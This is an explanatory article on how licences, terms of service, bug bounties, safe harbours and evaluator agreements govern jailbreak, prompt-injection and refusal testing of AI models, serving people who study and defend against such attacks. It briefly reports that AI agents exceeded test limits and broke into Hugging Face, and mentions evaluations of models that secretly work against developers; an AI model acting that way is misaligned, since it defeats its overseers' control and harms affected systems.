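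Meta doesn't license Llama 4's multimodal models, which take images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. Both released Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so a Paris company has no licence to test them by any method. According to Meta, an EU resident who works directly for a company based elsewhere may use them for that job, but not for a personal project.

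### Whether a developer could enforce the clause

A developer who wanted to enforce such a clause could rely on copyright, on contract or on both.

A copyright claim would fail if courts agreed with Henderson and Lemley that US copyright doesn't cover weights. Even if it does, breaking a licence is not always infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a US appeals court held that playing World of Warcraft with a bot, against the game's terms, breached a contract but did not infringe copyright, because the ban on bots didn't concern copying or any other right that copyright reserves to the owner. By that reasoning, using a jailbreak prompt that the licence forbids would probably breach only the contract. Fine-tuning is riskier because it produces a modified copy, and copyright reserves the right to modify a work to its owner.

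A contract claim doesn't depend on copyright in the weights. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another US appeals court enforced the licence packed with a telephone directory on disc, although it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. Developers could make the same argument about weights, but other courts have been readier to hold that federal copyright law overrides such contracts.

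The developer would also have to show that the tester agreed to the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court held that licence terms did not bind people who had downloaded a free program from a page where the terms were visible only if they scrolled past the download button. The court applied California law, which Meta also chose for Llama 4. Meta states that anyone who uses any part of Llama 4 accepts the licence, whether or not they clicked anything. Someone who got the weights from an unofficial copy and never saw the terms has a reasonable argument that they did not agree. A researcher who read the licence first has a weaker argument, because courts are more likely to find agreement when the user knew the terms.

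Responsible AI Licenses are a family of licences with standard use restrictions. Klyman cites an argument that a developer who uses one can't sue people who got the model from another licensee. Meta and Google try to avoid this problem by wording their licences as direct agreements with every user.

A developer who won a contract claim could seek compensation for its losses or ask the court to order the tester to stop and delete the weights, but a private test causes the developer hardly any loss. A copyright claim would offer the developer more, since US law lets owners who registered in time claim damages without proving a loss. Meta also requires anyone who uses Llama 4 to cover third-party claims against Meta arising from that use, so a test that harmed someone outside the lab could cost the tester the most.

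So far this is mostly theory. Henderson and Lemley knew of no lawsuit over responsible-use terms against safety researchers or anyone else. The enforcement Klyman describes happened on a hosted service, where OpenAI reportedly suspended the account of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, under a ban on building competing models. Klyman calls strict enforcement nearly impossible for local copies, and Meta confirms that it can't see what people type into a downloaded Llama model or what comes out. Meta would learn of a breach from an informant or from the tester's own paper, so the clause puts researchers who publish under their names at more risk than criminals who keep quiet.

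Klyman nevertheless expects restrictions to influence behaviour without lawsuits, arguing that companies will probably comply because of the legal risk and that most individuals have no interest in generating forbidden content anyway. Safety testers are an exception, since generating such content is often the purpose of the test.

A lawsuit against a single researcher with a private copy looks unlikely. A university or company may still refuse to approve a project that appears to breach a licence, and a funder may object later. If the research question doesn't depend on Llama, the simplest solution is to test Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer instead.

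### What accepting a gate adds

Some developers require people to accept terms before downloading anything. On Hugging Face, a developer can gate a repository so that visitors have to log in, agree to share their username and email address with the developer, and sometimes fill in a form. The developer can approve requests automatically or one by one, and only accounts with access can download the files. Meta gates its Llama repositories, showing visitors the licence and asking for details such as their country and affiliation.

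A gate mainly helps the developer by providing evidence that a named account accepted the terms on a known date. A developer who publishes weights without a gate may struggle, as Netscape did, to prove that a particular user knew about the terms. This evidence strengthens a contract claim, but it cannot create copyright in weights that have none. The text on the gate may contain conditions that the licence lacks, so the tester should save that too.

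Clicking to accept a licence can also bind an employer. Meta lets a person accept the Llama 4 licence for an organisation only if they have legal authority to bind it, and Google requires anyone who uses the older Gemma models for an organisation to declare that they have such authority. A student in a university laboratory may not have this authority, and should ask who does before accepting a licence on the laboratory's behalf.

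A developer can later withdraw an account's access, which stops new downloads but doesn't remove existing copies. Ungated copies of popular models are usually easy to find, but using one to avoid clicking to accept the terms gains little. Meta and Google both claim that use alone amounts to acceptance, and a tester who looks for a way round the gate knows that there are terms. An ungated copy may also differ from the developer's file. A tester who has to use one should compare its checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, with the developer's published checksum, if there is one.

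## What hosted services forbid

A permissive licence gives a tester no rights over a company's servers, where the company's own terms apply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to bypass safeguards without permission. They also restrict scripts, reverse engineering and training other models, so a tester can break the terms without attempting a jailbreak.

### Which contract, and which version

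Each company's contracts require both consumer and commercial customers to follow its usage policy. Which contract applies depends on how the tester reaches the model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals who use ChatGPT, with a separate version for people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Businesses and API customers accept the company's Services Agreement. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to the Claude app, and its commercial terms apply to anyone with an API key.

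OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their usage policies in autumn 2026 and published the new text weeks before its effective date, so a saved copy may not be the version in force. OpenAI announced its new *Usage policies* (2026) on 21 October, and they take effect on 20 November. Until then, the version of 29 October 2025 applies. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new policy takes effect on 12 November. Testers can recognise this policy by its rule against cruelty to models. It replaces the version that took effect on 15 September 2025, which Anthropic announced in *Usage policy update* (2025).

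Some business customers may be on an older version of the policy. Under the May 2025 edition of the Services Agreement, a policy update doesn't apply to an order form that OpenAI and the customer signed before OpenAI gave notice of the update, unless the law requires the change. A university with a signed contract should check the date on its order form before relying on the latest policy.

### Bans on bypassing safeguards

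OpenAI forbids individual users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its business agreement uses nearly the same words. OpenAI's usage policy also forbids "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI's summary of the November changes mentions neither ban, so both probably predate those changes.

The ban on unsolicited safety testing could mean that customers may not use OpenAI's models to test other people's systems uninvited, or that they may not test OpenAI's own models uninvited. It appears right before the ban on circumventing OpenAI's safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI had its own models in mind. If so, a tester who sends harmful requests in plain words and counts the refusals breaks the policy, even without bypassing any safeguards. OpenAI does allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", but in a passage about training other models.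 That permission would cover a test of how well a model does arithmetic, but probably not a test of how readily it helps with a weapon.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) forbids users from intentionally bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic". It gives jailbreaking and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) as examples. The clause also refers to "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", which might cover direct requests as well as tricks. Anthropic says that being blocked isn't in itself a sign of a violation.

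Google's API terms contain a similar ban. Its general terms also prohibit jailbreaking and adversarial prompting, except in authorised safety and bug testing programmes, according to *Google Terms of Service* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google may make exceptions to its generative AI policy for science, education, documentary work, art and cases where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. Google decides when to make these exceptions, so a researcher can't count on one beforehand.

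Less is clear about xAI and DeepSeek. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared both companies' terms with those of the other three and found that all five prohibit abuse of the platform. They add that such rules often cover breaching guardrails, but don't say which companies' rules do. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that the terms of 15 January 2026 for X, the social network that carries xAI's Grok model, explicitly ban bypass attempts, including by jailbreaking and prompt injection, but xAI has separate terms for its own services.

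### Scripts, extraction and training other models

The consumer contracts restrict automation, so a tester with 200 prompts may have to send them by hand. OpenAI forbids individual users to extract output "automatically or programmatically", and Anthropic forbids bots and scripts in the Claude app unless it has explicitly allowed them. A tester can automate the prompts by using an API key, which puts the tester under the business contract.

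Bans on reverse engineering affect testers who want to learn how a service works inside. OpenAI's definition of reverse engineering includes model extraction (rebuilding a model from its answers) and any attempt to discover the service's "underlying components". This could arguably cover a study that reconstructs a hidden system prompt or works out a filter's rules. OpenAI's new usage policy also forbids circumventing safeguards to extract "protected reasoning", presumably the hidden steps a model works through before it answers. Google forbids API users to extract or replicate any part of the service, including the weights.

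The rules on competing models can also apply to safety work. Suppose a lab has an OpenAI model judge whether a local copy of Gemma gives harmful answers, then uses the scores to train Gemma to refuse more often. From 20 November, OpenAI forbids using its outputs as labels, scores or rewards to train a model intended as a substitute for its own, even if someone else does the training. It is debatable whether a more cautious Gemma is a substitute for ChatGPT. The ban also covers evaluation outputs that someone later supplies for such training, so a lab could comply during the test and breach the policy afterwards by giving its transcripts to a model developer.

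OpenAI lets business customers train classifiers (models that sort text into categories) on its outputs as long as they don't distribute or sell the classifiers. A lab can therefore build a private detector of harmful answers, but the exception doesn't let it publish the detector. Anthropic's rule is broader and requires prior authorisation to train any AI model on Claude's outputs. Google bans the development of competing models, as ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* also reports.

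A company may also permit a test but restrict what the tester does with the results. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may use preview products only for evaluation and testing, and may not disclose the output to a third party, unless Google allows more in writing. Google exempts a list of models on its enterprise platform, including Gemini 3 Flash. A researcher could complete a permitted evaluation of an unlisted preview and be unable to quote any of its answers in a paper.

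### Research with a model and attacks on it

Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to find or exploit flaws in a computer system without the owner's authorisation. It allows lawful security research if the user owns or operates the system, has the owner's authorisation, or stays within the scope of a bug bounty or disclosure policy. For example, a researcher may ask Claude to look for weaknesses in her own web server. If Claude's filters block the work, she can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards.

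The exception doesn't let her attack Claude. It applies only to the policy's section on computer systems, and the ban on jailbreaking is in the section on abuse of Anthropic's platform. She also doesn't own or operate the computers that run Claude.

The distinction is harder to draw for a product built on Claude. Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent that uses Claude, and its engineers hide instructions in a fake customer email to see whether the agent obeys. The shop owns the agent and the email, but the engineers are also testing Claude's resistance to prompt injection, which Anthropic names in its ban. Read literally, the policy requires them to get authorisation first. This is odd, because Anthropic also makes the shop responsible for what its agent does, and a careful shop would want to run this test. Anthropic may well not object, but a shop that wants to be certain has to ask.

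OpenAI's usage policy has no equivalent exception. It forbids breaching "another's system or property", which implies that customers may test their own.

### The Bath comparison

Davidson and her colleagues at the University of Bath and Bath Spa University collected the five companies' terms in November 2025. They started with Anthropic's, the most detailed, and entered each clause in a table. They then checked whether the other four companies had equivalent clauses, and added any that Anthropic lacked. They grouped the clauses into 15 categories based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings. Anthropic has rules in all 15 categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in ten, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven.

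These counts are a poor measure of strictness. The categories came from two companies' headings, so those companies were likely to fill the most of them, and one vague sentence from DeepSeek may forbid as much as a page from Anthropic. A gap in the table doesn't mean that a company permits the activity. OpenAI has no entry under critical infrastructure, but an attack on a power grid's computers would plainly breach its rule on compromising other people's systems. The paper doesn't report whether a second reader would have sorted the clauses the same way.

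The comparison is more useful for identifying research that the terms might forbid. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI requires approval for national security purposes, which could affect any project with military funding. The November version adds law enforcement. OpenAI also forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from personal traits or profiling, which could stop a study of online warning signs of extremist violence. Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and a psychologist who measures mood in social media posts might need such a system. Experiments in which participants believe they are talking to a person may conflict with bans on impersonation at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Davidson and colleagues inferred these effects from the documents and say that interviews with affected researchers would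 help confirm them.

They say, without the same doubt, that the terms would prohibit attacks on guardrails, even though this research is important. This is right by default but too broad, because Anthropic allows jailbreaking that it has authorised and Google exempts its own testing programmes. Anyone can also study DeepSeek-R1 on their own hardware under the MIT licence.

### A third-party host and a rented machine

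The table applies the terms of the host Together AI and the cloud provider AWS to three tests on Google's Gemma models.

| Test | Gemma 4 on Together AI | An older Gemma model on Together AI | Gemma 4 on a machine rented from AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in plain words | Probably breaches nothing | May breach Google's ban on driving the model to act against its policy | Breaches nothing unless the test is illegal or violates someone's rights |
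| Jailbreaks aimed at the model's trained refusals | Might breach Together AI's ban on unauthorised vulnerability tests | Breaches Google's ban on bypassing safety filters, and might breach Together AI's ban | Breaches nothing unless the test is illegal or violates someone's rights |
| Prompts meant to get past a filter that the host runs | Probably breaches Together AI's ban | Probably breaches both companies' bans | Doesn't arise, because the tester controls any filter |

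The uncertainty about Together AI comes from the word "vulnerability". In computer security it usually means a flaw that lets an attacker do something the system's owner didn't intend, such as read other customers' data. Persuading Gemma 4 to write something harmful reveals a weakness in Google's training, which the tester could also find on their own hardware. A filter that Together AI has added is part of its service, so trying to bypass it fits the ban much better. A tester who doesn't know whether there is a filter can't be sure whether they are testing the model or the service, and should ask Together AI before starting.

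Testing an older Gemma model on Together AI is riskier, because Together AI requires users to obey each model's terms, so a jailbreak that breaks Google's policy also breaks Together AI's rules. Together AI can close the user's account even if Google never finds out.

A private file of harmful answers on a machine rented from AWS is usually neither illegal nor a violation of anyone's rights. The clearest exception is material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children.

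Cloud companies also sell access, under other terms, to models that they or their partners run. Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller, and forbids access through unauthorised ones. OpenAI's new policy requires prior approval for any intermediary that gives other people direct access to its models. Using an intermediary therefore doesn't free a tester from the developer's rules on a closed model, and a tester whose intermediary lacks approval could lose access halfway through an experiment.

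### What happens to testers who break the terms

Anthropic says it may warn users it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. It also forbids banned users from switching to another account and forbids anyone else from giving them access, so a researcher who loses an account over one experiment may lose Claude for all their other work. OpenAI can suspend or close an account for breaching its terms or usage policies, and users can appeal. It promises to make reasonable efforts to notify business customers first, but it can act without notice where necessary.

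An experiment that triggers a safety review can also make later experiments less reliable. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic may train models on conversations flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. A confidential set of harmful prompts could end up in the training data for the next Claude model, which might then refuse those prompts without being any safer on new ones.

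The contracts also expose testers to claims for damages. OpenAI's business agreement generally stops both sides from claiming lost profits, but a customer who breaches the listed restrictions, including the ban on bypassing safeguards, loses this protection. Damages normally can't exceed what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, but that limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a planned jailbreak qualifies.

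Little is known about how often companies use these powers against researchers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for July to December 2025. Roughly one appeal in thirty succeeded. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and don't show how many of the accounts belonged to safety testers. They also leave out warnings, so a researcher who was warned and stopped wouldn't be counted.

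Public cases add little, because OpenAI's reported suspension of ByteDance was unrelated to safety testing, and Henderson and Lemley knew of no lawsuits over responsible-use terms.

Strict wording is a poor guide to how a service enforces its rules. xAI said it would suspend people who used Grok to make sexual images of women and children. But Davidson and colleagues cite a count of at least 20,000 such images from 25 December 2025 to early January, and write that xAI had done little to stop them.

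A company can also hinder testers without taking action against their accounts. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes restrictions that Anthropic introduced because Claude had become so effective at speeding up AI research. One critic warned that secretly degrading the model could hinder the outside firms that test frontier models for safety. Secret degradation would be worse for testers than a ban, because they would unknowingly publish results about a weakened model.

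### Why the bans are so broad

The usual argument for a broad ban is that a company can't tell a researcher from an attacker by their prompts. Both may send the same request for malware, and an attacker can claim to be a researcher. The exceptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are consistent with this argument, though neither policy states it outright. OpenAI decides on exceptions by looking at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitment to comply. A prompt is poor evidence of any of these. Anthropic likewise requires people to apply for its verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

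Davidson and colleagues reply that the public needs research on these models from people outside the companies. They want policymakers and research institutions to press for a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms. It would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under appropriate ethical oversight, much as academic licences do for commercial software. An institution could then vouch for the researcher, and the company wouldn't have to guess from the prompts whether the research was genuine.

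This answer works well for a university team with an ethics committee, but much less well for an independent tester whom no institution will vouch for. The companies' argument justifies blocking a suspicious account until someone has checked who is behind it, but not turning away people who identify themselves and explain their test beforehand. Testers also need somewhere to apply, but when Davidson and colleagues read OpenAI's policy in November 2025, they found no direct link for requesting the review that it required for national security work.

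## Getting permission to test a hosted model

A tester has four main ways to get a company's permission to attack its hosted model. A published safe harbour covers anyone who meets its conditions. A bug bounty rewards people who find the kinds of flaws the company names. A researcher access programme gives selected applicants free credits or deeper access. An access agreement can let an outside evaluator study models and records that the public never sees. Companies generally give deeper access to fewer people and keep more control over how they use it.

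| Route | Who qualifies | What they may test | What they may publish | Who can end it | Cost in independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safe harbour | Anyone who meets the conditions | Systems the company lists | Usually the findings, after a period for fixes | The company, for future research | Small, though the company sets the scope |
| Bug bounty | Anyone, or applicants the company accepts | A target and a type of flaw that the company names | Sometimes nothing without the company's consent | The company | The company chooses the question and may pay only for successes |
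| Researcher access programme | Applicants the company accepts | Released models, sometimes with deeper access | Depends on the programme | The company | Researchers may avoid criticism to keep their access |
| Access agreement as external evaluator | Organisations the company picks | Whatever both sides agree, including unreleased models | Often a report that the company reviews first | Depends on the agreement | The company influences the scope, the evidence and sometimes the staffing |

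### The 2024 proposal for safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some of these companies already promised not to sue security researchers, but the promises covered conventional flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks and harmful outputs. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether someone had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still not know whether the promise applied.

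The paper reports that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. It withholds most details to protect the researchers, but describes one case in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found what he called a visual plagiarism problem in its image generator. The paper found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies. It also reports that researchers avoided offensive or dangerous subjects for fear of repercussions, but this comes from informal conversations with colleagues. The paper acknowledges that this sample excludes anyone who was put off the work altogether. Many researchers had turned to Meta's Llama models, partly because running a local copy doesn't require an account that a company could suspend.

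Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith researchers for breaking its terms, for unauthorised access to its computers or for bypassing its technical protections. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. It would also agree not to use possible harm to its interests as a reason to restrict research. Both promises would cover any behaviour that the usage policy forbids.

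In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. Anyone who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies. A researcher who broke these conditions would lose the protection. The company would not be the only one to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, and in a dispute the researcher might have to justify the work in court.

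The paper describes two ways to run the technical safe harbour. A company could let universities, nonprofits or public bodies approve researchers in advance. Each partner would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan already acts as such an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could keep its usual moderation and add an appeals process with published criteria and, ideally, outside reviewers. Approval in advance only works if the company accepts a wide range of partners, and Longpre and colleagues warn that the company might pick very few or exclude its critics.

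OpenAI responded to an early draft by adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour, although according to the paper the scope stayed unclear. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI, still found in a later policy brief that few companies gave good-faith safety researchers concrete protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of its models and lets Anthropic alone judge good faith, an arrangement that Longpre and colleagues had criticised a year earlier.

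### HackerOne's safe harbour clause by clause

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It is a standard promise that clients can adopt for their own programmes. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the US Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

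HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* declares good-faith AI research to be authorised activity. Such research looks for a flaw or unintended outcome in a way designed to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. Under HackerOne's guidance, this includes safety bypasses, so a jailbreak can qualify. The statement's examples of conduct that may not qualify include withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data and copying the system to build a competitor. Researchers who are unsure should ask the company first.

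The next clause requires that the company adopting the statement own or control the AI system, and that the researcher report the research to the company while the programme is active. Read strictly, this doesn't protect a researcher who sends 200 prompts, finds nothing and files no report. Researchers should therefore send at least a short note even when they find nothing.

If the research qualifies, the company makes three promises. It exempts the researcher "on a limited basis" from terms of service and acceptable use policies that would interfere with the work. It won't sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If a third party brings legal action, the company will make known that the research was in good faith if the researcher asks and the company has the information, but it doesn't promise to pay for a lawyer.

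The company also doesn't promise to keep the researcher's account open. The exemption from its terms suggests that it shouldn't suspend someone for a permitted test, but an automated system might, and the statement provides no way to appeal. So HackerOne has adopted most of the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but little of the technical one.

HackerOne advises its clients not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. Neither rule appears in the statement itself, so it is unclear whether adopting it binds a client to them. HackerOne also explains that adopting the statement doesn't change a programme's scope. If a company displays the safe harbour badge on its programme page but lists only its website as a target, the badge doesn't give anyone permission to jailbreak its model.

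HackerOne's announcement names no AI developer that has adopted the safe harbour. It names Anthropic as a customer, but the AI safe harbour field is blank in HackerOne's 7 May 2026 record of Anthropic's public bug bounty. The bounty's policy puts jailbreaks out of scope and still makes legal protection depend on Anthropic's "sole determination". Anthropic had accepted HackerOne's older safe harbour, for conventional security research, in a disclosure programme that it has since closed. For any other developer, a tester can look for the badge and then check whether the scope includes the model.

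Someone who has downloaded the weights gains little from a safe harbour like this. Gemma 4's licence already permits any test, and Google neither owns nor controls the tester's computer. Meta's policy for Llama 4, however, bans bypassing safeguards even on local copies. Written permission from Meta would be much safer than relying on the statement's exemption from acceptable use policies, even if Meta adopted the statement. To use the exemption, a tester would have to argue that a downloaded copy is a system Meta owns, which it is not in the ordinary sense, and Meta's programme would also have to list it as a target.

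When a third party hosts a model, the host's adoption of the statement doesn't bind the model's developer, or vice versa. For example, if Together AI adopted the statement, Google's policy for older Gemma models would still apply.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

A bug bounty can permit a test that the company's terms otherwise forbid, but only against the target it names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened for applications on 23 April and covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

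The moderation rule makes the bounty a test of the whole service. A prompt that overcame the model's trained refusals would count as a success on a local copy, but it would fail in the bounty if it set off OpenAI's monitoring. The bounty also covers only Codex Desktop, so a participant who tried the same prompt in the ChatGPT app would be outside its scope and subject again to OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards.

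OpenAI invited a vetted list of biology testers and also reviewed new applications. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and smaller, discretionary awards for partial success. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. It ended testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

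That agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It makes sense to keep a working prompt secret, since anyone who read it could use it to get dangerous biology answers. There is less reason to hide that a jailbreak exists, because customers and governments could use that information without learning the method. The agreement also seems to cover failed attempts, so a participant who spent a month without success couldn't say so.

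An unclaimed prize would also be hard for outsiders to interpret unless they knew how many people tried, how long they spent and how skilled they were. A payout is clearer evidence because it proves that one prompt defeated the safeguards on those five questions, but it doesn't show how often ordinary requests succeed.

Anthropic runs a comparable bounty through HackerOne, separate from the one that excludes jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the bounty covers universal jailbreaks in deployed systems with ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards for more capable models. It is also meant to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects attacks. Neither company's bounty is designed to measure how often a model refuses, so a tester who wants to publish a refusal rate has to ask for permission another way.

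### Researcher access programmes

Access programmes suit that kind of study better because the researcher usually proposes the question. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these programmes gave selected researchers deeper access to released models, and that some offered subsidised credits. Credits alone don't waive a usage policy, so a researcher who plans to use jailbreaks should get written confirmation of which restrictions the company is lifting, for which account and until when. The confirmation should also cover whether the company can review or delay publication.

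Access may depend on whom the applicant knows. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that contact with OpenAI's employees helped, and say that applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing. They suggest that some companies had too few staff to handle the applications. Silence is particularly awkward for careful researchers, who can't tell a slow approval from a refusal and have no permission in the meantime. Longpre and colleagues want companies to publish their selection criteria, answer by a deadline and give reasons.

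An access programme can make researchers less independent even if the company never edits their papers. Researchers who need access again next year have a reason to choose a topic that won't embarrass the company. Companies could reduce this pressure by letting someone else choose the researchers, as the 2024 proposal recommends.

### OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators

A tester with an ordinary account can't answer some safety questions, such as whether a model misbehaved during training or whether staff ignored a warning. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of some models before release. It also gives some evaluators models with lowered safeguards, to measure what the models can do when safeguards don't stop them. Outside testing also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models tested by two outside partners had acted beyond the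 tests' intended limits.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study the behaviour and risks of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would give evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved versions of models and conversations with staff. Much of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend.

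| Evaluator | Subject | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and selects the staff whom Apollo can interview |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish |
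| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

The details in the last column come mainly from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other observers share the basic complaint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good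 Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to run the pilot voluntarily, but agrees that the access falls short of the promise.

OpenAI has good reason to keep some source code from outsiders, and an evaluator can say in its report which files it didn't see. Choosing the interviewees could distort a result more, because an evaluator can't easily tell what other employees would have said. OpenAI's announcement does include protocols for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, and it provides for publication with responsible disclosure periods.

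A lack of time can limit an evaluation as much as secrecy can. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first gave them two days on site and they eventually had six. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's agreement, by comparison, gives it four months.

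An earlier METR project shows how a company's review can affect a published report. OpenAI had asked METR to assess the methods OpenAI used to study the risks of gpt-oss. After OpenAI reviewed the report, METR (2025) left its conclusions unchanged but removed a comparison with an unpublished draft, because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. The comparison helped show how OpenAI followed up one of METR's recommendations. Its removal was a small loss, which readers know about only because METR disclosed the edit.

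METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists most of its past evaluations as partnerships with developers. It lists the evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, both open-weight models, as done without company involvement. Evaluators who work this way don't need to negotiate staff, dates or wording with the developer, but they learn nothing about how it trained the model or monitors its own service.

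### The EU Code of Practice

The routes described so far depend on what each company chooses to offer. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

Companies that sign this chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models after release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The access includes the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can provide it through an API or its own hardware, or by publishing the weights. It must also publish its criteria for selecting evaluators.

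The companies promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. This covers both lawsuits and account suspensions, while HackerOne's statement doesn't clearly cover both. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company also can't train models on the evaluators' prompts without permission.

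By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The main limitation for testers is that the promise protects only evaluators the company has given access to. Someone who jailbreaks Claude from an ordinary account can't rely on it just by calling the work an independent evaluation.

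### Whether safe harbours protect attackers

A company that promises not to punish jailbreaks might also protect people who want weapon instructions for their own use. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what someone did, and that calling oneself a researcher would not be enough. The company could still sue an attacker who broke the conditions by causing harm or keeping a flaw secret, and criminal law would still apply.

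This is a convincing defence of the legal safe harbour. Someone planning a crime has little to fear from a breach-of-contract claim, so the company gives up hardly any deterrence by waiving it. A dishonest tester could still report a minor flaw and withhold a serious one, and would lose the protection only if the company found out.

The technical safe harbour is riskier, because nobody can take back a dangerous answer after finding that the researcher acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers, and that a company may need to review some exemptions in advance. The universities or nonprofits in their proposal could do this review and check who the researcher is. OpenAI already screens people for its biology bounty by affiliation and experience.

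Checks should be stricter for some subjects than for others. A company has good reason to verify someone's identity before it lets them seek answers about biological weapons. For a study of flattery or political bias, it could leave the account open and review any suspension afterwards. In either case, an outside reviewer should decide disputes, because a company that judges its own critics may mistake embarrassing research for research done in bad faith.

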